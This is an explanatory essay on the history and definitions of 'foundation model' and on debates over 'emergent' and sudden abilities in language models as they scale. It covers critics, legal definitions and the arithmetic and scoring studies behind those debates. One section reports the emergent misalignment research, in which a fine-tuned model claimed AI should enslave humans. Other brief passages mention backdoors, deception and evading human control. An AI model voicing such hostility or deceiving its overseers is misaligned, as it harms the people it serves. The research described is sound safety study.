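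Bommasani and Liang write that the current path is not inevitable. They want developers to stop scraping data indiscriminately and to respect the people the data come from, and they want large technology companies to have less control. These proposals would change how the models are built, whereas Bender had asked whether people should use them at all. The Stanford report does oppose deploying some models, but a center that planned to train foundation models was unlikely to conclude that nobody should train them.

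Riedl's objection is harder to test than whether a model understands the word "not". Foundation models did come to dominate AI, so the assumption in the name was correct as a forecast. But Riedl could reply that a name from a prestigious university helps attract the people and money that make the forecast come true. Testing this would require knowing whether investors and researchers were responding to the name or to the models' performance.

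The timing suggests that performance mattered more. Google had put BERT into its search engine almost two years before anyone used the term, and OpenAI had presented GPT-3 in 2020. Liang told Potts that he was a skeptic until GPT-3 surprised him with how many tasks it could do, and that he would not have started a center because of BERT. He guessed that within ten years researchers would build models differently, and hoped that the new approach would be more modular and easier to understand.

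### Attention

Bender also tweeted that exaggerated claims for foundation models "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Marcus and Davis agree, and point out that many of AI's famous successes were systems designed for a single kind of problem, such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the Go program AlphaGo. They complain that the Stanford report ignores older techniques, as well as what linguists know about language and psychologists about thinking. They write that it is fine for a random person to like foundation models, but that Stanford's support for one approach sends a signal to the whole field.

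Malik considered the same problem over a longer period. After more than forty years in AI, he believed that the field usually invests too much in its current approach and misses the next big idea. He didn't object to large companies spending their money on language models, but he thought universities should support many different approaches, because nobody knows where the next AlexNet will come from. AlexNet was the neural network whose success at recognizing images in 2012 persuaded the field to take up deep learning.

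Bommasani and Liang reply that attention to foundation models does not have to displace other work, and that the models might even lead to breakthroughs in other approaches. Members of the center also did research that was unrelated to these models or even contradicted the case for them, and many remained skeptical.

Eight months later, Liang told Potts that all his attention was on foundation models. He had previously worked on semantic parsing, which turns sentences into precise logical forms, and still found something "fundamentally dissatisfying" about models without a basis in logic. But he said more and more of "the action" was in foundation models, where there was more progress to make and more urgency. Liang is only one researcher, but he directed the center, and his account is closer to Bender's and Malik's prediction than to his own reply.

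It is unclear whether the name caused such changes. Liang gave GPT-3's abilities as his reason, and by early 2021 about a quarter of the language-processing papers that Bender and colleagues sampled already cited BERT. A test would count the papers, grants and academic posts in other approaches before and after August 2021, and try to separate the effect of the name from that of the products companies released around the same time.

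### The earlier criticism

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Tech Brew that the Stanford group had renamed something that already had a name. She called this "an attempt at erasure" because anyone who searched the web for "foundation model" would not find out that Timnit Gebru had lost her job at Google after criticizing large language models. It was easy to treat "foundation model" and "large language model" as synonyms, and Tech Brew's editors had to correct the same article because its first version implied that all foundation models were language models.

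Bommasani and Liang accept that the new term could weaken or even erase the history of criticism. They think writers should address this risk by explaining that history, rather than by calling models of images or proteins "language models". They also argue that the name makes the criticism more serious, since a fault in a model matters more when many other systems are built on that model.

The Stanford report acknowledges the earlier work, citing Bender and colleagues in its opening paragraph, and Margaret Mitchell, another of their collaborators, spoke at the workshop. Whittaker's fear also depended on the new name replacing the old one, which did not happen. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, "large language model" became far more common. "Stochastic parrot" also became familiar enough for the American Dialect Society to choose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

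### The name in law

The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before the Stanford report appeared. The draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which was awkward for models without a particular purpose. ChatGPT made the problem urgent. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, used the term "general purpose AI systems" in its version of December 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament chose "foundation model", with a definition close to Stanford's. According to the encyclopedia article *Foundation model*, the Parliament's definition required large-scale training on broad data, a design "for generality of output" and adaptability to many distinct tasks.

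Adams and colleagues describe the negotiations that followed. The Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to publish certain information. The Council preferred a voluntary code of conduct, because it feared that regulation would hold back young European companies. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final Act also has tiers. The Stanford term did not survive in the final text, which calls these models "general-purpose AI models", according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

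The Stanford group had rejected almost the same name two years earlier. The legal definition keeps the group's phrase "self-supervision at scale", but only as an example of how developers might train such a model. The main test is whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition also keeps the idea of an unfinished model, in a clause about integrating it into downstream systems.

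This changed which models count. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly the number needed to train a model with a billion parameters. BERT was the Stanford report's first example of a foundation model, but it would probably not qualify because it has 340 million parameters and cannot write usefully. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For instance, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took. Researchers have mostly kept the older term and its wider meaning. Tech Policy Press' *A false confidence in the EU AI Act* equates the two terms and still gives BERT as an example.

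In the United States, President Biden used the term "dual-use foundation model" in an October 2023 executive order. "Dual-use" is an established term for technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear power. The order's definition begins much like Stanford's, with broad data and self-supervision, but also requires at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. The Commerce Department proposed that companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA.

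Rights and labor groups complained that the order's most concrete category of model concerned only national security, leaving surveillance, discrimination and working conditions to weaker rules. The order addressed some of these issues elsewhere, but the biases that Bender, Gebru and colleagues had written about did not affect which models the definition covered. Whittaker's worry was therefore partly justified, though the problem came more from the term "dual-use" than from "foundation".

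President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Adams and colleagues say its approach has persisted in Commerce Department proposals and in guidance from the government's standards institute. But they cite documents from 2024 and January 2025, which are weak evidence that the approach outlived the order.

The term has lasted longer in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI transparency law, on September 29, 2025. Its definition of a foundation model has three parts: a broad set of training data, design "for generality of output" and adaptability to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The last two repeat almost word for word what the European Parliament proposed in 2023 and the EU then dropped. Adams and colleagues trace the definition to the Stanford report and think the debates over the EU's Act probably influenced the changes. They also warn that phrases like "broad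 data set" are vague and that people will probably dispute them.

### Beside "frontier model" and "LLM"

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers of "frontier models", which the law defines as foundation models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The term ordinarily means one of the most advanced models of the moment, but the law's threshold is fixed, so an outdated model above it still counts unless legislators change the definition. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year. New York's RAISE Act also uses "frontier model".

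Britain also moved early toward the word "frontier." In April 2023, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. By September, it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it turned the group into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Officials there had become most interested in what the most capable models might do. The Competition and Markets Authority, which is concerned with how a few suppliers might control what other companies build, used "foundation model" in the title of its first report on these models that September.

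As of 2026, people usually call the technology behind chatbots "LLMs," even though many of these models also process images. "Frontier model" is common in debates about safety and regulation. "Foundation model" remains common among academics and in California's law, where frontier models are one kind of foundation model.

The term has also spread in the sciences, which the Stanford report mostly left out. The encyclopedia article on the term lists astronomy, radiology and chemistry among the fields that use such models. The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, uses the term for its Evo models, which learn from DNA sequences, and the chip company Nvidia uses it for GR00T, its model for humanoid robots. The Stanford group wanted a different term because "language model" is a poor description of models like these.

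## What did academics mean by "emergence"?

The Stanford report used the old word "emergence" in more than one sense. This matters because emergence is the report's main reason for caution, and a behavior that nobody designed calls for different precautions from one that nobody predicted or one that appears within months.

### Several meanings in one report

Early in their introduction, Bommasani and colleagues write that emergence means a system's behavior is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Programmers construct a tax calculator rule by rule, whereas a training algorithm induces the behavior of a spam filter from labeled emails. Deep learning made some hand-written steps unnecessary, including SIFT, a 1999 procedure that describes a spot in a picture by the directions in which the brightness changes around it. When a neural network trains on photographs, units in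 its first layers usually become detectors for edges at various angles, although nobody wrote a rule about edges.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" applies this broad definition to the machine learning of the 1990s, including logistic regression, a standard method that fits one weight to each input. Under it, a bank's logistic regression for predicting who will repay a loan has emergent behavior as much as GPT-3 does.

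Two pages later, they write of "surprising emergence which results from scale". Their example is GPT-3's in-context learning, which they say nobody anticipated. But a behavior can be induced without resulting from scale or being unexpected. Edge detectors are induced, for example, but small networks learn them too, and by 2021 researchers expected them. In their reply to critics that October, Bommasani and Liang again mixed these senses of emergence. They credited very large models with "surprising emergent capabilities", and later wrote that in all foundation models "structure emerges from the data".

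People can also disagree about whether an ability was anticipated. Steinhardt, the Berkeley statistician who responded to the report, saw the first hint of in-context learning in an OpenAI model from 2018, two years before GPT-3.

### More is different

Steinhardt thought the report's definition "better matches the definition of a self-organizing system", which arranges itself without a central plan, as an economy or a living thing does. Such systems often produce emergent behavior, but he used the word "emergence" only for a qualitative change in behavior that comes from varying a quantity. For example, ice warmed from −10°C to −1°C stays solid, but a little more heat melts it. The report's definition hardly applies to this example, because the ice has not learned anything.

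His examples from machine learning include arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 after a thirtyfold increase in size, and similar abilities that another group obtained by training a network for longer. The second example makes his definition broad too, because training time is a quantity and an edge detector also appears only after enough training.

Steinhardt took the slogan "More Is Different" from the title of a paper by the physicist Anderson (1972), who worked at Bell Laboratories and later won a Nobel Prize. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest of science, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

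He began with ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The laws of quantum mechanics do not favor either side of the base, and the nitrogen flips through it and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and every one that a living thing makes twists in the same direction. Physicists say that symmetry is broken when a molecule lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it.

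The change in this example is gradual, with the rate falling from one molecule to the next until it is practically zero. Anderson also wrote about abrupt changes, such as the formation of a crystal, though he noted that phase transitions are mathematically sharp only in an idealized, infinitely large system. By "more", he meant more particles, whereas in Steinhardt's ice example the quantity that varies is temperature.

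Anderson did not use the word "emergence" in the article. He warned that there may be "no useful parallel" between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biology or culture. People who apply his slogan to language models are drawing such a parallel, and they need evidence for it from the models themselves.

### Grammar that nobody taught

Linguists and language researchers used "emergence" for structure they found inside trained networks. *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020) examined what networks learn about grammar when their only task is to predict a hidden word. Christopher Manning also co-wrote the Stanford report.

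One way to look for grammar is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Manning developed and which the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains. A grammarian can draw any sentence as a tree that links related words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the tree links "chef" to "was", although five words stand between them. BERT represents each word *i* in a sentence as a vector *h*ᵢ. The researchers looked for a single matrix *B* that would make

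‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words *i* and *j* in the tree

for every pair of words in many sentences. If they can find one, then connecting each word to its nearest neighbors rebuilds the tree. It did so approximately for many sentences, with both BERT and the earlier system ELMo. Since the researchers needed sentences with known trees to find *B*, the grammar could in principle have come from the probe. But *B* is one simple transformation that stays the same for every sentence, which leaves little room for this.

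The team found similar evidence in other tests. Stanford HAI's *How AI Systems Use Mad Libs to Teach Themselves Grammar* (2020) gives the example "to plug a few diversified Fidelity funds". BERT treated "plug" as a verb and "funds" as its object, despite the words between them.

Here "emergent" has the meaning that the Stanford group adopted a year later, since BERT was trained without grammar labels. Manning told HAI that the models "self-organize to discover and learn the structure of human language", which supports Steinhardt's reading of the report's definition. He also said that this happens as models get bigger, but researchers can find a syntax tree inside BERT without comparing models of different sizes. According to *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (2026), later studies also found that language models parse text, but how they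 learn to remains "essentially unknown".

### Abilities that smaller models lack

Steinhardt's meaning became the standard one in research on language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, including Bommasani and Liang, adapted his definition and cited Anderson for it. For language models, they narrowed it to abilities that are "not present in smaller models" but are present in larger ones. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The 2022 paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences.

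Three-digit addition is a typical case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the problems right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from the way they score the answers.

Even without that dispute, whether an ability counts as emergent depends on which models people have built. In a broader arithmetic test, GPT-3 did better than guessing at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters succeeded where LaMDA and GPT-3 had failed with more than twice as many. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. They acknowledge that an ability first seen in a large model may later appear in a smaller one.

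By Wei and colleagues' definition, the Stanford report's main example of emergence, in-context learning, is emergent on some tasks and not on others. GPT-3 used it to do better than fine-tuned systems on a trivia test, but its score had risen smoothly with size, so they do not necessarily count this result as emergent.

The older meanings still appear in the paper. Wei and colleagues also call the tasks unpredictable because pretraining did not explicitly include them, which is close to the report's phrase "implicitly induced". They describe the field's move toward general-purpose models as an "emergent sociological shift", meaning a change in what researchers do.

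### Emergence as a shorter description

David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, object that very little of this is emergence in the scientific sense. They cite *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of about 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abrupt improvement. The three think that emergence need not be abrupt and that surprise depends too much on the observer to be a good criterion for it.

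In their view, a property is emergent when a system reorganizes so that a shorter description can predict what it will do. For example, quantities such as pressure and total mass can be used to predict how water flows through a pipe, without tracking the position of every molecule. They call this coarse-graining. By this definition, showing emergence in a language model requires evidence from inside the network, because a correct answer could come from either a compact concept or a huge number of memorized patterns.

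A sudden improvement doesn't settle whether an ability is emergent. A computer program may do nothing useful until its author adds the last loop, but nobody would say that the ability had emerged when the program then worked. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that training on vast amounts of text could be a form of programming, in which case a jump in performance might mean only that the last piece was in place. They also reject the comparison with water freezing, because temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of interdependent words and parameters.

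One of Krakauer and colleagues' more promising examples is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But another team described this as a large bag of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to predict moves. They also mention a study in which a network's errors fell sharply as it acquired an internal representation of syntax. The grammar trees inside BERT look like similar evidence, since a few links summarize thousands of numbers.

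*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) offers a definition between this one and that of Wei and colleagues. An ability is emergent if learning a general structure in the data causes sudden gains on narrower tasks. The researchers trained Transformers on an artificial language and found that performance on narrow tasks began to improve suddenly once the models learned its grammar. Percolation theory, which describes how adding links to a network eventually connects most of it, let them predict how the timing of the improvement would change when they changed the data. So an ability can arrive suddenly and still be predictable, at least in a small artificial setting.

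The strict definition can exclude abilities that matter in practice. Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence incomplete for every kind of emergence claimed in language models, but a company that discovers its new model can write malware has to deal with that whether or not the ability rests on a compact internal concept.

### Four cases

The table applies the main meanings to the same four cases.

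| Meaning of "emergent" | Edge detectors in an image network | GPT-3's in-context learning | Three-digit addition | Ice melting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training induced it and nobody built it in | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, there is no training |
| Nobody anticipated it | No, developers expect them | Partly, since earlier models gave hints | Nobody could read the required size off smaller models | No |
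| Varying a quantity changes the kind of behavior | Only if training time counts | Yes, with model size | Yes, with model size | Yes, with temperature |
| Large systems have it and small ones lack it | No | On some tasks | Yes, among versions of GPT-3 | Yes, since a single molecule cannot melt |
| A shorter description predicts the system | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

Edge detectors and melting ice each clearly fit one meaning of "emergence" but fit another poorly. GPT-3's abilities fit several meanings at once, which probably contributed to the confusion between them.

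### What each meaning implies for risk

If emergent behavior is behavior that nobody built in, developers can't check it by reading the code. An auditor can read the rules of a tax calculator, but no line of code in BERT explains why it ranks one web page above another. Small networks have the same problem because they also learn their behavior from data. Developers have to test the system from outside or find ways to look inside it, as Hewitt and Manning did.

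If larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack, a company that tests a small version of a model may learn little about what the large one will do. The Stanford report's idea of studying small models to learn about bias in large ones works only if bias changes with size in a regular way. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, larger models did better on a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, but on another test bias could grow with size when the question was ambiguous. Even detailed knowledge of how a system works may not be enough to predict its behavior. Anderson points out that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it.

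Steinhardt expected some abilities to appear suddenly, and wrote that a skill such as hacking could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. From this he drew further conclusions about deceptive systems and slow institutions. His argument also depends on developers building larger models quickly, because an ability that appears suddenly as models grow will appear suddenly in time only if they grow fast. They were growing fast then, with little more than a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If growth slowed, there would be more time to prepare.

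Evidence that abilities improve smoothly would weaken Steinhardt's argument more than the report's. Bommasani and colleagues' argument requires only that nobody knows what a model can do or how it will fail, which can be true even when an ability grows gradually.

Krakauer and colleagues, using the definition from complexity science, value emergence because it lets people predict and control a system without tracking all its parts. A language model with emergent concepts in this sense would be easier to oversee than one that relied on millions of unrelated tricks. The Stanford group, by contrast, used the word to explain why the models are hard to understand.

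Wei and colleagues add another meaning with "emergent risks", which include risks that might exist only in future models or that nobody has characterized yet, such as hidden backdoors and unintended deception. The phrase is therefore little more precise than "new risks", and a policymaker could easily assume that the evidence on sudden abilities applies to all these risks.

### Emergent misalignment

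In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the problem. When they asked the model a selected set of questions about other things, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

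Nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people, so this is emergence in the Stanford report's sense. Betley and colleagues also presented it as a surprise. But they had changed the training data, not the model's size, so the result does not fit Wei and colleagues' definition. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made this clearer in June 2025, when they produced the same effect in a model with half a billion parameters, a third as many as GPT-2.

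The report's meaning therefore survived in the name of a well-known finding, while formal definitions kept the scale meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities as those that appear suddenly once size or computation crosses a threshold, although it adds that researchers dispute the suddenness. Krakauer and colleagues found both uses in the literature, with some researchers calling a jump in test scores emergent and others using the word for any skill a model was not explicitly trained for, such as legal reasoning or analogies.

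Emergent misalignment also counts against the Stanford report's prediction that adaptation would change a foundation model only lightly. A small amount of fine-tuning for one narrow task changed how the model answered unrelated questions. A company that tested only the model's code would have missed the change.

The effect may even be emergent in the stricter sense. Also in June 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a few internal features largely controlled the effect, and they associated the strongest one with a "toxic persona". Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behavior. If these features work the same way in other models, developers could monitor them during fine-tuning instead of guessing which unrelated questions to ask.

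## Do new abilities really appear suddenly with scale?

When the Stanford report came out in August 2021, the best-known evidence that abilities could appear suddenly was GPT-3's arithmetic. OpenAI had trained eight versions of the model, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The score on three-digit addition rose from 8% for the second-largest version to 80% for the largest.

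These figures don't show whether the score jumped at a particular size or climbed steadily between the last two versions. Each version was less than three times as large as the one before it, except the last, which was more than 13 times as large, and OpenAI had no version in between.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan and colleagues also found that models' loss on the correct answers to arithmetic problems fell smoothly as the models grew. Loss is the penalty that training reduces, and it is low when a model gives the right token a high probability. But they also noticed "phases of learning". When they asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only still larger ones got both right.

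Sudden improvement can also happen during the training of a single network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny Transformer on half of a division table modulo 97, where the numbers 0 to 96 wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network got nearly all of these examples right within 1,000 training steps. It showed almost no skill on the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. Its loss on the unseen half got worse between step 100 and step 100,000, so someone watching it would not have expected success.

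The length of the delay still depended on the amount of training data. In a similar task, when the network was trained on 25 to 30% of the table, each 1% cut in the training data lengthened the delay by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared. Results from a network that fills in one small table are weak evidence about language models, but they show that performance can stay flat for a long time before real learning.

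### Smooth on average, uneven on particular tasks

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a large model's overall performance is predictable but its performance on a particular task can be hard to predict. A model's average loss on ordinary text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computation in the right proportions. These curves, called scaling laws, had held over several orders of magnitude. But the score on a particular task can stay flat and then rise, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a given day than for a season.

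They thought this combination was risky. A company can predict that a larger model will be better overall, which makes the expense easier to justify, but it can't predict which harmful things the model will be able to do.

Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, they give two examples of sudden gains, the second more convincing than the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The version with 280 billion scored 60%. But the next largest version had only about 7 billion parameters, an even wider gap than GPT-3's, so the rise may have been gradual. Google's program-writing models are better evidence because two of the large ones were close in size. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters,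 after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

Wei and colleagues then looked more widely, at the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, which researchers had contributed. Two of the team sorted the results by hand. They counted 67 tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose clearly above it. On 25 of these the rise came with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, and on the other 42 only with Google's later model PaLM. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and never beat chance on 45. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, for example because the results were too noisy.

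Sudden improvement was common but far from universal, and Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in where it happened. Tasks involving analogies or social reasoning were among the most likely to improve suddenly. A fairly low share of mathematics tasks did, which surprised the team because arithmetic had been one of the earliest examples.

They also describe a failed forecast. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the reason might be that it predicts each word only from the words before it. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later beat chance with the largest PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and three times as many parameters.

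Some training and prompting methods also looked useless at small scale. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering helped only those with about 100 billion parameters or more. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped much larger ones. A laboratory that tried either method only on small models would probably have abandoned it. However, another group soon got instruction fine-tuning to work on an 11-billion-parameter model with a different network design.

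### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start with a model that has *N* parameters and assume that its loss per token falls smoothly as *N* grows. Its chance of getting a single token right is then

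*p*(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*)

where *c* is positive and *α* is negative, so *p* rises smoothly toward 1. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is about *p*^*L*. The average number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which changes in proportion to *p*.

For a five-token answer, the two scores look very different:

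| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, the chance of getting a token right rises by the same amount, so the number of wrong tokens falls evenly. The chance of a perfect answer, however, rises by only 5 points in the first step and by 26 in the last. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With 20 tokens, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces a perfect answer about 1% of the time, compared with about 82% for a model that gets each token right 99% of the time.

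Small tests make the curve look sharper still. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems, so a reader may conclude that it lacks the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a shortage of large models can have a similar effect, as the gaps in size between versions of GPT-3 and Gopher illustrate.

The researchers tested this explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four sizes of GPT-3 that were then publicly available. Scores jumped as the models got larger when only entirely correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. But there is a 26-fold gap between the two largest sizes, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which makes it as hard to confirm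 a smooth curve as a sudden jump.

They next examined published results from BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei had marked by hand appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use these methods, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them too. In a more direct test, the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

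Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network got every character in a series right.

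These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump where the underlying change is smooth, though they can't show that every jump in a language model has this cause. The paper explicitly allows that models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's article about the work, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Which jumps survive

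Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while accuracy stayed at chance, which supports Schaeffer's explanation. But on the three tasks where they tried scores that give partial credit, the jumps remained. Jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where the model makes only one choice and small errors can't compound over the length of an answer.

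The most detailed reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues in China. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

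Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with the kind of continuous scores that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. The probability that models assigned to the right answer still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they explain why this can mislead. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while a confidently wrong model can score as high as 2. A small model can therefore improve toward 0.75 by becoming less sure of its wrong answers, without knowing any more. No model scored better than 0.75 before the threshold.

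Wei and colleagues had seen something similar on three multiple-choice tasks, where larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so the loss fell for wrong options as well as right ones. Some of the smooth progress behind the jumps may come from this effect, including some of what Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

Du and colleagues' result is a strong reason to doubt that scoring explains everything. However, scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the result shows a bend in the curve more than a leap. Du and colleagues also warn that the 2.2 threshold depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so another developer could not simply reuse it.

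A real jump in ability could have several causes. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that networks learn many small, separate skills. If a task needs several of them together, a model might fail until it learns the last one. Schaeffer and colleagues think this idea deserves more study. Ethan Caballero and others suggest that the scaling law can break at some point. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this could be true alongside their own account, since some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to.

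The choice of score also depends on what people want to know. Someone who asks for a sum usually needs every digit right, and someone who asks for a program needs it to run. A model that gets four digits out of five right has made progress that matters to a forecaster, but its sum is still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people judge answers as all-or-nothing. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work had fully ruled out emergence.

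Arithmetic is less of an on-off ability than the early graphs suggested. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports tests of models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding two numbers. All of them except a version of Gemini that could run code became clearly less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable share of mistakes by 20 digits. This is roughly what one would expect if small errors add up along an answer. But at least 55.6% of each model's mistakes came from wrong carries or misaligned digits, so the errors are not just the random slips that the formula *p*^*L* assumes.

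### Forecasting from smaller models

If progress is smoother than it looks, developers should be able to predict a large model's abilities from small ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes small-scale experiments as a standard part of building language models. Developers use them to choose training data, for instance, because trying every mixture at full size would be far too expensive. The paper also warns that the results are not always reliable, partly because on some tests only models trained with a lot of computation beat chance. If every small model scores zero on a test, developers have no trend from which to predict a larger model's score.

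*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews two ways researchers have tried to get around this. Shengding Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil, which has a model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can distinguish it from one that succeeds once in 1,000. With this finer measure, they could use small models to predict a larger model's chance of solving a task. Charlie Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models on the task itself. The ability then appeared at a smaller scale, which they used to estimate the scale at which it would appear without fine-tuning.

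Both methods require choosing the task in advance, and they work best when the large model is simply a bigger version of the small ones, which it often isn't. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar amounts of training computation can differ a lot, because later training often brings out abilities that pretraining left hidden. It therefore estimates the best performance, rather than the average performance, that developers can reach with a given amount of computation. This seems more useful for safety, since a dangerous ability matters even if only the best-trained models have it.

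### Sudden or unforeseen

Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could know exactly what a foundation model could do. Critics of sudden emergence have weakened this claim for tasks already identified. With a good measure and enough smaller models, developers can forecast some abilities on these tasks. But a forecaster who saw only models above the loss threshold could not have predicted performance on the exam questions that Du and colleagues studied.

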